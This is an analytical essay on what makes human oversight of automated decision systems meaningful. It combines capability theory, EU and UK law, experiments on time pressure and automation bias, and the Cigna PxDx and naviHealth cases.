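A pair of terms from the philosophy of free will matches Nussbaum's more closely. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* (2013), distinguishes a narrow ability, which consists of skills and the mental and physical capacity to use them, from a wide ability, which also requires the means and the opportunity. A pianist with no piano has only the narrow ability to play. For a single overseer and a single act, these terms could replace "internal" and "combined". Nussbaum's terms are more useful for judging institutions because, unlike Vihvelin's, they tie both the skills and the conditions for using them to duties that somebody owes. An agency that promises claimants a human review, for example, also takes on the duty to make that review possible.

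### Control over systems and distrust of overseers

Some standards for human control apply to the system or the institution as much as to the person watching. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for meaningful human control over autonomous systems, called tracking and tracing. As Crick (2026) summarises them in *Human rights in the loop*, tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that people can trace its behaviour back to someone who can understand their role and bear responsibility for the consequences.

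The fraud system fails the tracking requirement. The warehouse worker's claim depends on which weeks he worked, but the system spreads his pay evenly over the quarter, so its output doesn't vary with that fact. An engineer could fix this by making the system obtain weekly figures before it raises a flag. The system would then respond to the right reason even if no officer intervened. Someone who applied only Nussbaum's test might spend a lot on the officer's working conditions and never consider this repair, which would spare her many of the flags.

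Tracing raises a separate question about responsibility. Suppose the officer had everything she needed but the agency kept no record of who had confirmed which flag. A claimant who wrongly lost his rent money would then have nobody to hold to account. A log of signatures would not satisfy the requirement, because the officer who signed must also have been in a position to understand her part and answer for the result. She is often not in that position when she has three and a half minutes for each flag.

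Johann Laux's 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust" shifts the focus from the individual reviewer to her institution. In Crick's summary, competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. Laux takes from democratic theory the idea that institutions should expect people in power to fail, and should limit the damage when they do. Nussbaum's test is met once the officer has the skill and the conditions to use it. On Laux's principle, the agency should also check her work, perhaps by having a second officer re-examine a sample of the flags she has confirmed.

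Kasneci and Kasneci call for "explicit tests of reviewing power", the scholarly proposal closest to the four-step argument. They also describe how an organisation might supply what its reviewers need. It could set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, give reviewers the primary evidence, and define measurable routes for overriding and escalating decisions. It should name one person responsible for the end-to-end safety of the deployed system, and decide in advance what level of failure will lead it to halt or roll back the system.

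Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest indicators, including the average review time per case. At the benefits agency the average would be three and a half minutes, when a proper check takes twenty, so an auditor could find the problem in an afternoon. They present their work as a perspective rather than an experiment, and give no data on whether organisations that adopt these measures catch more errors.

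### European law

European data protection law deals with the overseer only indirectly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this restriction just by having a clerk sign every decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

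The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates oversight directly. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools and benefits agencies use to make decisions about people. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

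These clauses divide between skill and conditions as follows.

| Clause | Skill in the overseer | External conditions | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change it; all the relevant data | The organisation making the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) | Understanding what the system can and cannot do | A way to monitor it and detect anomalies | Provider |
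| Article 14(4)(b) | Staying aware of automation bias | None named | Provider |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Interpreting the output correctly | Tools and methods of interpretation | Provider |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Judging when to reject an output | Being able to disregard, override or reverse it | Provider |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Judging when to stop the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Provider |
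| Article 26(2) | Competence and training | Authority and support | Deployer |

Article 26(2) lists competence separately from authority and support, so "competence" there can only sensibly mean something internal to the person. Sterz and colleagues use the word more broadly, but the four-step argument depends on the narrower sense. Under the article, a deployer that appoints a well-qualified reviewer must also give that person authority and support.

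Sterz and colleagues find Article 14(4) poorly organised. It lists a requirement as concrete as a stop button alongside one as vague as understanding a system's limits. It names only automation bias among the many psychological effects that can impair an overseer. It also requires her to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention the input. That omission would matter at the benefits agency, because the output ($3,600 of undeclared pay) is easy to interpret and the mistake is in how the system handled a quarterly total.

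Neither article mentions time or requires that an overseer be safe from reprisal if she disagrees with the machine's output. A lawyer could reasonably argue that "necessary support" covers both, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European benefits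 agency with an older fraud system might therefore have until then to give its officers what Article 26(2) requires.

The amending regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but changed some related rules. Article 4, on AI literacy, now requires providers and deployers to help their staff develop their knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the weaker rule mostly affects other staff. For systems embedded in products, the Commission may now limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 14, where other product legislation gives at least equivalent protection. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, so although a provider might in future follow a different rule about the stop button, the hospital using the device would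 still have to assign someone competent and give her authority and support.

### British law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's approach after leaving the European Union but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", in the words of the law enforcement version, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended by the 2025 Act. The general rule uses the same test.

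The statute does not specify any skill the officer must have or any condition she needs to use it. But it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This factor can reveal the machine's share in the decision, which a list of the officer's powers would not. If she confirms the fraud score almost without exception, a court might doubt that she contributes much, whatever her job description says. However, her decisions could also match the score because it was usually right, so this factor alone cannot settle the matter.

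The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, has the task of explaining what "meaningful" human involvement requires. It opened its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), to consultation on 31 March. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

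A legal briefing for employers, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, calls for "active and genuine" involvement, which it describes, in essence, as a person being able to influence the decision before it takes effect and having the authority to change the outcome. The benefits officer meets both requirements. She sees each flag before payments stop, and she can clear it on her own signature, but she lacks the time to find out which ones to clear. An employer that checked only for timing and authority would conclude that her involvement was meaningful, so any other condition, such as having enough time, would have to be read into the word "genuine".

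In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights offered a fuller standard in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Crick reports that the committee said the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds a condition from engineering, that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view "within the time available".

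Being informed depends on both the file and the reader. An employer can also do a good deal to produce independence, even though it resembles a character trait. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it, and that one possible remedy is to withhold the machine's output until the reviewer has formed her own view. An agency could do the same with its fraud score. The committee's standard therefore covers both what Nussbaum calls internal capabilities and the external conditions for using them, though it doesn't separate the two. The standard is only a recommendation, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the government's deadline for responding to the committee's report passed with no commitments.

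### Who has to fix what

Nussbaum's distinction is useful mainly because it connects a failure of oversight with a remedy. But it doesn't identify who can provide that remedy, and many different parties can control the conditions outside the overseer. At the benefits agency, managers set the daily quota, a supplier designed the screen, the payments office chose the four o'clock cut-off, and the legislature may be the body that asks employers only for quarterly totals. The AI Act handles this better because it separates the provider's duties from the deployer's. An assessor using Nussbaum's terms should likewise record who can supply each missing condition.

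Sometimes no person is able to oversee a system effectively. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that some systems, such as fuel injection controls in a car, act too fast for a person to intervene. They also argue that watching in real time as a language model changes complex software is not meaningful oversight, because even the developers often don't understand what a change will do, though automated tests or formal guarantees can check it. A second reviewer can catch the first one's slips, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them understands the kind of failure involved. In such cases the organisation has to restrict what the system may do or check it by other means, and should not offer a person's approval as the safeguard.

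The distinction also leaves out intentions, which an agency has to address through recruitment and supervision. Sterz and colleagues likewise find little in the AI Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since it regulates what people do, not what they want. Its penalties do, however, give organisations a strong reason to comply.

The test can accommodate attention more easily. The person watching the self-driving fleet may be well trained and have full information, undisputed authority, a working brake and no fear of punishment, yet still miss the one vehicle that goes wrong. Nussbaum's definition doesn't limit the external conditions to the usual five, so an assessor can also require work that an ordinary person can stay focused on. This requirement belongs among the external conditions because almost anyone doing the job would lose focus, so replacing her would not help.

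Traceability concerns what other people can find out and do after the officer has acted, so it does not fit into the test in this way. Crick observes that someone may not know that AI influenced a decision about them, and that a general account of how a system works may not help them challenge a particular result. The warehouse worker needs notice, reasons and somewhere to appeal, most of all when the officer had every condition in place and still made a mistake.

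In European law, the distinction could help most in interpreting the word "support" in Article 26(2). If competence and training make up the skill, then authority and support should together cover whatever a competent person needs to use it. For the benefits officer, this would include twenty minutes for each flag she is supposed to check, the weekly pay figures, and a manager who doesn't count her corrections against her. The European Union has now added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and the Commission could adopt this reading in them.

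## Time, workload and information

Suppose the agency connects its fraud system to more employers' records and the number of flags doubles. The benefits officer now receives 240 flags in an eight-hour day, so she has two minutes for each. A proper check still takes twenty minutes, because she has to telephone the employer for the weekly figures. If she does nothing else, she can check 24 flags a day, or 10 per cent.

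Even 24 is too high, because she also has to deal with the flags she doesn't check. If she glances at each of those for thirty seconds, she uses nearly two hours and has time for only 18 proper checks.

### Any case but not every case

As with her old caseload, the officer can check any one flag but not all of them. In symbols, write xᵢ = 1 if she properly checks flag i, and xᵢ = 0 if she doesn't. Her day has 480 minutes, so

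20(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₄₀) ≤ 480

and at most 24 of the x's can equal 1. Any one of them can, and so can any 24, but no 25 can.

Sen accounts for this by defining capability over combinations of functionings. Someone whose income covers either food or rent can eat or keep her home, but no combination open to her includes both. Similarly, the officer can check the warehouse worker's flag and 23 others in a day, but she cannot check all the flags.

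The philosopher G. A. Cohen described the same structure in his 1983 essay *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*. Ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door will let only one person out before it locks for good, and nobody tries. Cohen argues that each person is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but only as long as the others don't use their own freedom to leave. Together they suffer what he calls collective unfreedom, since they cannot all go. He was answering the claim that workers are not forced to sell their labour because any of them could set up a small business. He thought that may be true of almost any individual worker, although there is room for only a few to do it.

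At the benefits agency, the officer's time plays the role of the key in Cohen's example, and there is enough of it to let out 24 of the 240 claimants. The claimants are worse off than Cohen's ten prisoners in two respects. Every wrongly flagged claimant wants to get out, whereas the prisoners are content to stay. A claimant also can't reach for the key himself, as a prisoner can. He depends on the officer to choose his flag, and he probably doesn't know that she is choosing.

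How much this matters depends on what the agency has promised. If it promised that an officer would look into any flag a claimant complained about, and ten people a day complained, the officer has time to spare. If it promised that an officer would check every accusation before payments stop, she lacks the capability to do that, even though she is capable of checking any one of them.

### Teams, samples and triage

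Ten officers with 24 flags each could keep the larger promise, but this would take eighty hours of work a day. The agency could also divide the job by having clerks telephone the employers. If each officer then needed only five minutes per flag, she could deal with 96 a day, and three officers would be enough. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe oversight teams with divided roles in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. Nobody in such a team has the whole capability, because the clerk can't judge the figures and the officer has no time to obtain them. The "assigned person" in step 1 of the argument therefore has to include a group that works together. The assessor must then examine how work passes between its members, because three skilled officers can do little if the clerks fall a day behind.

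An agency that won't pay for more staff has to leave most flags unchecked, so it must choose which ones to check. Suppose that a third of the 240 flags are wrong, as before, which makes 80. Suppose also that a proper check always finds the error and corrects it in time.

| Arrangement | Flags checked | Wrong flags corrected, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, flags chosen at random | 24 | About 8 |
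| One officer, triage that doubles the share of wrong flags among those she sees | 24 | About 16 |
| One officer, perfect triage | 24 | 24 |
| Ten officers | 240 | 80 |

One officer can catch at most 24 errors, or 30 per cent of the total, under any method of choosing cases. Better triage is still useful, but an agency that needs a higher catch rate has to add review time or produce fewer wrong flags.

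Random sampling does little for the people flagged that day, but it helps the agency learn how often the system is wrong. Over twenty working days the officer would check 480 flags, enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. A director who learned that a third of the agency's accusations were false would have good reason to suspend them all, which would protect far more people than the officer's own corrections. Sampling works less well for rare errors. If only five of the day's 240 flags were wrong, a random sample of 24 would miss all five about 60% of the time.

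How well triage works depends on who or what sorts the cases. The agency might sort them by fraud score and send the officer only the doubtful ones. The warehouse worker would then lose, because $3,600 of apparently undeclared pay looks like a clear case and would not reach the officer. A rule that picked out employers who file only quarterly totals would catch his case, but someone would have to notice the problem with quarterly totals before writing the rule.

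In her contribution to the seminar report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg adds that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples, and may happen always or only when an affected person asks. Review on request takes little staff time, but it leaves the claimant to find the error. He has to know that he can challenge the accusation and have the payslips to do so.

Somebody has to answer for the 216 flags that nobody checks. The officer had no time for them, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible. The manager who set her quota or the director who approved the sampling plan is a better candidate, provided they know how many flags go through unread. The agency can make sure they know by recording those flags as unreviewed instead of putting the officer's signature on them. A European agency would have a further reason to do this, since the 216 would probably count as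 solely automated decisions under the data protection guidelines even with her signature.

### How overseers divide too little time

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put people in a similar position. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists each received two exercises with 41 student answers each, already graded by an AI system. They had twenty minutes to check the grades, or about fifteen seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to check.

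Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches. Some worked out where the AI was weak and looked there for points it had wrongly awarded, and some concentrated on borderline cases, where a small mistake could matter most. Others chose the tests that were easy and pleasant to grade, which is understandable but leaves the hard answers unread. The workshop data cover what participants did and how they felt about it, but not how many wrong grades they caught, so they do not show which approach protects students best.

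Faas and colleagues drew up twelve considerations for designing an overseer's interface by combining these findings with SMART, a model from organisational psychology under which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and agency, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. Participants had asked for a clear account of their role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the process, and contact with other overseers and the AI.

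A better screen could give the benefits officer most of that, and might well shorten each check. But 240 checks would still not fit into a day if each one included a telephone call. Langer and colleagues list time and resources among the conditions of oversight, alongside interface design, workload and training. They also think organisations can make oversight effective only by adjusting it repeatedly. For the agency, this would mean measuring what the officer misses at 240 flags a day and changing the number of flags.

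### Experiments on time pressure

The arithmetic counts each flag as either checked or not. In practice, a hurried reviewer looks at each case, and several experiments have tested how hurrying affects her judgement.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 pathology experts, most with more than fifteen years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of twenty tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was a working system, accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

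An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Half of these cases occurred under the countdown, so time pressure did not make the experts more likely to be misled, but it did seem to make their mistakes bigger. When the AI misled them, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

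The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" means the estimate the expert made alone. An expert who first said 20 per cent, then saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30, scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The finding about bigger mistakes is less secure because it compares two groups of nineteen cases.

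The 7 per cent figure probably understates the experts' risk of being misled. Its denominator includes all the judgements in which the AI was on the right side and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among misleading estimates must be higher. But the experts would have changed their minds in some cases over the two weeks even without AI.

The AI also made the experts more accurate under the countdown. Their average error was 15.3 points when they worked alone and 12.2 with the AI, which suggests that hurried staff do better with it than without it. But a reviewer who relies on a fairly good system can become more accurate overall while getting worse at resisting its mistakes. An employer who presents her as a safeguard is claiming that she can resist those mistakes, and a lower average error doesn't show that she can.

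As Rosbach and colleagues point out, time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. Experts could also do the task in their experiment by eye, so less time meant a rougher estimate. The benefits officer's check includes a telephone call that takes a roughly fixed time. If she has two minutes and the call takes ten, she can't make it, and her review loses the one step that could have shown her the error. Experiments with quick visual tasks may therefore understate how much a heavy caseload affects work like hers.

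Results elsewhere are mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that people under time pressure rely more on outside tools. It assumes this effect when validating a new measure of reliance on AI, testing whether twenty people given one hour for a coding task score higher than twenty given four. But Rosbach and colleagues also cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns decisions in emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which participants with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's.

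*Raising the Stakes* (2025) points the same way. Participants who had more to lose took longer over their decisions, yet they tended to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong, though this was a trend and not a firm result. A person with extra time but no new information may spend it on the AI's recommendation, and a plausible recommendation can become more convincing the longer they consider it.

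### Cigna's medical directors

The best-known case of hurried review comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checked each claim against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted a given test or treatment, and flagged any mismatch. Doctors employed as Cigna's medical directors then signed the refusals in batches. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

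That comes to about a hundred hours of doctors' time for all 300,000. One director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which at the average pace would have taken about forty hours. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken the same doctor some 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, which no plausible amount of skill or diligence could have fitted into two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

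Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that refusing a claim in the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the claims were worth about that much, so Cigna had simply paid them. Reviewing each refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. When a proper check would cost more than the sum at stake, one honest response is to decide in the claimant's favour, as Cigna used to do.

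Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he had only learned he had one from that test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few patients would persist that long over $350, so appeals were a weak substitute for checking claims beforehand.

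Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors operated PxDx. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court said the plain language of the plans required the director to make the decision, and did not let an algorithm make it "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also considered a California statute that lets only a competent, licensed professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. It reasoned that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

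This is close to the four-step argument. The lack of time was enough, so nobody had to show that the doctors were unqualified. But the court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. It also found that three of the six patients' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx, so those three could not sue over its use. All six lost their legal claim for the unpaid benefits. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) later denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

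The allegations have not yet gone to trial. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed in August, Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to spend late October 2026 to March 2027 arguing over whether the case may proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

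A doctor who did take her time at Cigna shows what the minutes can buy. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*, report that Debby Day, a medical director, kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared for her, including the wrong name, the wrong body part and the wrong disease. In one case a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, and the nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the entry and so prevented an almost certain refusal. (She says that her managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job.)

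Day found those mistakes because she had the files. Former employees said the doctors who signed PxDx refusals saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic details about the patient. Even with more time, those doctors would have had very little more to read.

### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer needs something to compare the AI system's output with. The benefits officer's screen does not show which weeks the warehouse worker worked. With twenty minutes and no telephone, she could only check the system's arithmetic by dividing the quarterly total by thirteen weeks.

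An explanation from the system might help, depending on what it contains. If the screen showed that the system had spread the pay evenly over the quarter, an officer with eleven years' experience would see the danger at once, but she would still need the payroll to learn whether this man had stopped work after four weeks. An explanation that only listed "$400 a week in undeclared earnings" as the reason for the flag would repeat the error and make it more persuasive.

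The pathology experts could see the AI's reasons and the cells it had detected, and they could inspect the tissue themselves. They still moved, on average, about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands by length of service, and reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up. The gap between the least and most experienced bands was therefore about 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown.

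*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, published in 2020 by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives more encouraging evidence. It is about the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports the county should investigate. A tool that draws on the county's records gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some calls. The researchers could later work out the correct scores and compare the screeners' decisions when the score shown was right with their decisions when it was wrong.

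The screeners paid attention to the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This was probably because they had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history themselves, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the rest of the case.

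In Nussbaum's terms, the screeners had a combined capability. Their training would have been of little use if the county had shown them only the score, and people without that training would have learned less from the callers' accounts. However, the study counts a score as wrong when it differs from what the tool should have displayed, so it shows that screeners were sensitive to miscalculation, not that they knew which children were in danger. They also missed some wrong scores.

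Later research on the hotline supports the same explanation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of screening decisions. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 9 percentage points, and would have been 20 if the county had simply followed the tool. In interviews, the screeners said they weighed the whole case and allowed for what the tool left out. The results on accuracy were less clear, so a reviewer with independent information may improve decisions in one respect without improving them in all. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022), which drew on observations and interviews, found that workers used details of a case that the model did not capture.

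The order in which a reviewer receives information can also matter, but forming her own view before she sees the machine's output takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. An agency that allows two minutes per flag would therefore be tempted to put the fraud score at the top of the screen, although an officer with twenty minutes could look at the payroll before seeing the score.

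For the benefits agency, the Allegheny study suggests putting the weekly pay records next to the fraud score, or giving the officer time to ask for them. But the records must be independent of the mistake she is looking for. If the employer had typed $5,200 when the worker earned $2,500, the quarterly total, the fraud score and the employer's payroll might all agree. The officer could phone the payroll clerk, hear the same wrong figure and confirm the flag in good faith. She would also need the worker's own payslips or bank statements, and enough time to contact him for them.

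## Authority and the cost of disagreeing

Suppose the benefits officer has twenty minutes to check the warehouse worker's flag against the weekly payroll and his payslips. She finds that he earned the whole $5,200 before he claimed any benefits. Whether she can protect him depends on what her employer means by "authority". She needs permission to clear the flag, clearing it has to keep his payments going, and she has to be able to do so without suffering for it.

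An agency can supply any one of these without the others. The officer has permission to clear flags, but she can withdraw a confirmation only until the four o'clock cut-off. If she confirms the flag and finds the mistake at half past four, her permission does not help him. As for penalty, her manager's monthly table singles out the officers who clear the most flags. An auditor could find the permission in the staff manual and the cut-off by testing the software. The table may appear in neither, so the auditor would have to ask officers what happens to people who clear a lot of flags.

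### When a cost empties an option

Sterz and colleagues treat an unattractive option as a real one, unlike a pseudo-option such as a stop button that doesn't work. The officer's power to withdraw a confirmation is a pseudo-option after four o'clock. Her manager's table only makes clearing flags unattractive. But if the manager dismissed anyone who cleared more than five flags a month, it would seem odd to say she could freely clear a sixth.

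A simple model helps to locate the change. Let B be the value the officer places on clearing a flag that really is wrong, and L the penalty she suffers if she clears one that turns out to be right. Clearing also costs her c more than confirming would, in paperwork, awkward meetings or a worse place in the table, whether or not she is right. Nobody blames her for confirming a wrong flag. If she thinks the flag is wrong with probability p, clearing it is worthwhile to her when

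pB > (1 − p)L + c

or, rearranged,

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

| What clearing costs her | B | L | c | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A modest penalty for mistakes | 10 | 10 | 0 | More than 50% |
| A severe penalty for mistakes | 10 | 90 | 0 | More than 90% |
| A modest penalty, plus a cost every time | 10 | 10 | 6 | More than 80% |
| A modest penalty, plus a cost as large as the good she does | 10 | 10 | 10 | Certainty is not enough |

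She can overcome a severe penalty for mistakes by checking more carefully, so extra time and better records help her. But time and records can't reduce c, the penalty she bears even when she is right. Once c is as large as B, she has no reason to clear a flag that she knows is wrong.

B depends on the person. An officer with savings, or an unusually strong conscience, might clear the flag and accept the consequences, which is a reason to say the option still exists. But the agency has told claimants that its review protects them, and it can't rely on exceptional officers to keep that promise. A fairer standard is what an ordinarily conscientious officer would do. If few such officers would clear the flag given the consequences the agency imposes, the option gives the claimant no real protection, even if it remains open to the officer. Sen's reply to Williams about options open only at extreme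 sacrifice follows similar reasoning.

Some burden on disagreeing is reasonable, however. An officer who cleared every flag unread would let real fraud through, and a penalty for careless clearances discourages that. The trouble in this model comes from penalizing only one kind of mistake and from burdening officers even when they decide correctly.

### Options held by favour

Suppose the officer clears whatever she believes is wrong, and nothing happens to her because her present manager ignores the monthly table. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still say that she lacks the capability to do this. In *Capability and Freedom* (2001) he defends Sen's approach but argues that it commits Sen to a demanding idea of freedom, in which a person with a capability should get what she prefers, whatever that is, without needing anyone's goodwill. The officer needs her manager's goodwill, because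 the manager could start enforcing the table tomorrow.

Sen replied that this concern was important but capability should remain a separate idea. He imagined a disabled woman who can't leave her house unaided. She might have no help, or volunteers who always come when she wants to go out, or paid helpers who must do as she asks. On Pettit's view, she is unfree with the volunteers as well as with no help, because she depends on their kindness. Sen objected that this misses the large difference the volunteers make to her life. He wanted to record that difference as well as her dependence.

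Sen's position suits oversight better. An office with a tolerant manager protects claimants today, so an assessor should rate it higher than an office with a hostile one. But the assessor should also record what that protection depends on. In *Disadvantage* (2007), Wolff and De-Shalit argue that a person is badly off if she can't count on keeping what she has, or can secure one thing only by risking another, as when someone takes dangerous work to feed a family. Nussbaum connects their idea of capability security with institutions. She asks how well a capability is protected from market forces and power politics, and mentions written constitutions, which are hard to amend, as one way to protect it.

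Pettit is concerned with the power one person holds over another, even if it is never used, while Wolff and De-Shalit are concerned with how likely a loss is. A manager who could enforce the table but certainly never would satisfies Wolff and De-Shalit but not Pettit. In an office the two concerns often overlap, because people prepare for what a manager might do. If the officer sees a one-in-five chance that her next manager will hold each past clearance against her, with a penalty of 30, the expected penalty is 6. This is the case in the third row of the table, where she must be more than 80 per cent sure before she clears a flag, even though nobody has threatened her. A written rule that clearances can't count against her would remove that fear more reliably than her manager's assurance.

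### The one per cent target at naviHealth

The most detailed account of the possible consequences of disagreeing concerns naviHealth, which the US insurer UnitedHealth Group has owned since 2020. The company manages patients' care after they leave hospital for Medicare Advantage plans. These are the privately run form of Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. Case managers, typically nurses or therapists, collect the records, run the tool and decide whether to press for more care. A physician decides whether to stop payment.

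In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on the company's internal documents, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The documents showed that in 2022 case managers were expected to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the days the tool projected. For 2023 the company cut this to less than 1 per cent. It measured the difference across all of a manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay just under 101 days in total.

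One case manager had 27 patients. If the tool projected 17 days for each, as it did for one of them, the total would be 459 days, and a 1 per cent target would allow about four and a half days beyond that. Letting one patient stay an extra week would exceed the target unless others left early. The 3 per cent target would have allowed nearly fourteen days. The 2023 target also included "short stays", such as when a patient goes back to hospital soon after arriving. If the company counted those at their actual length, a patient who suddenly got worse and returned to hospital would have improved the manager's figures.

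In the model's terms, this is a cost of being right. A case manager who correctly judged that someone needed another week used up the allowance as quickly as one who was mistaken. Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. They also said managers wanted explanations when patients appealed and so stayed longer, so a case manager could have to answer for a disagreement that wasn't hers. One former employee, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload, and the company had first given her a performance plan and chances to improve.

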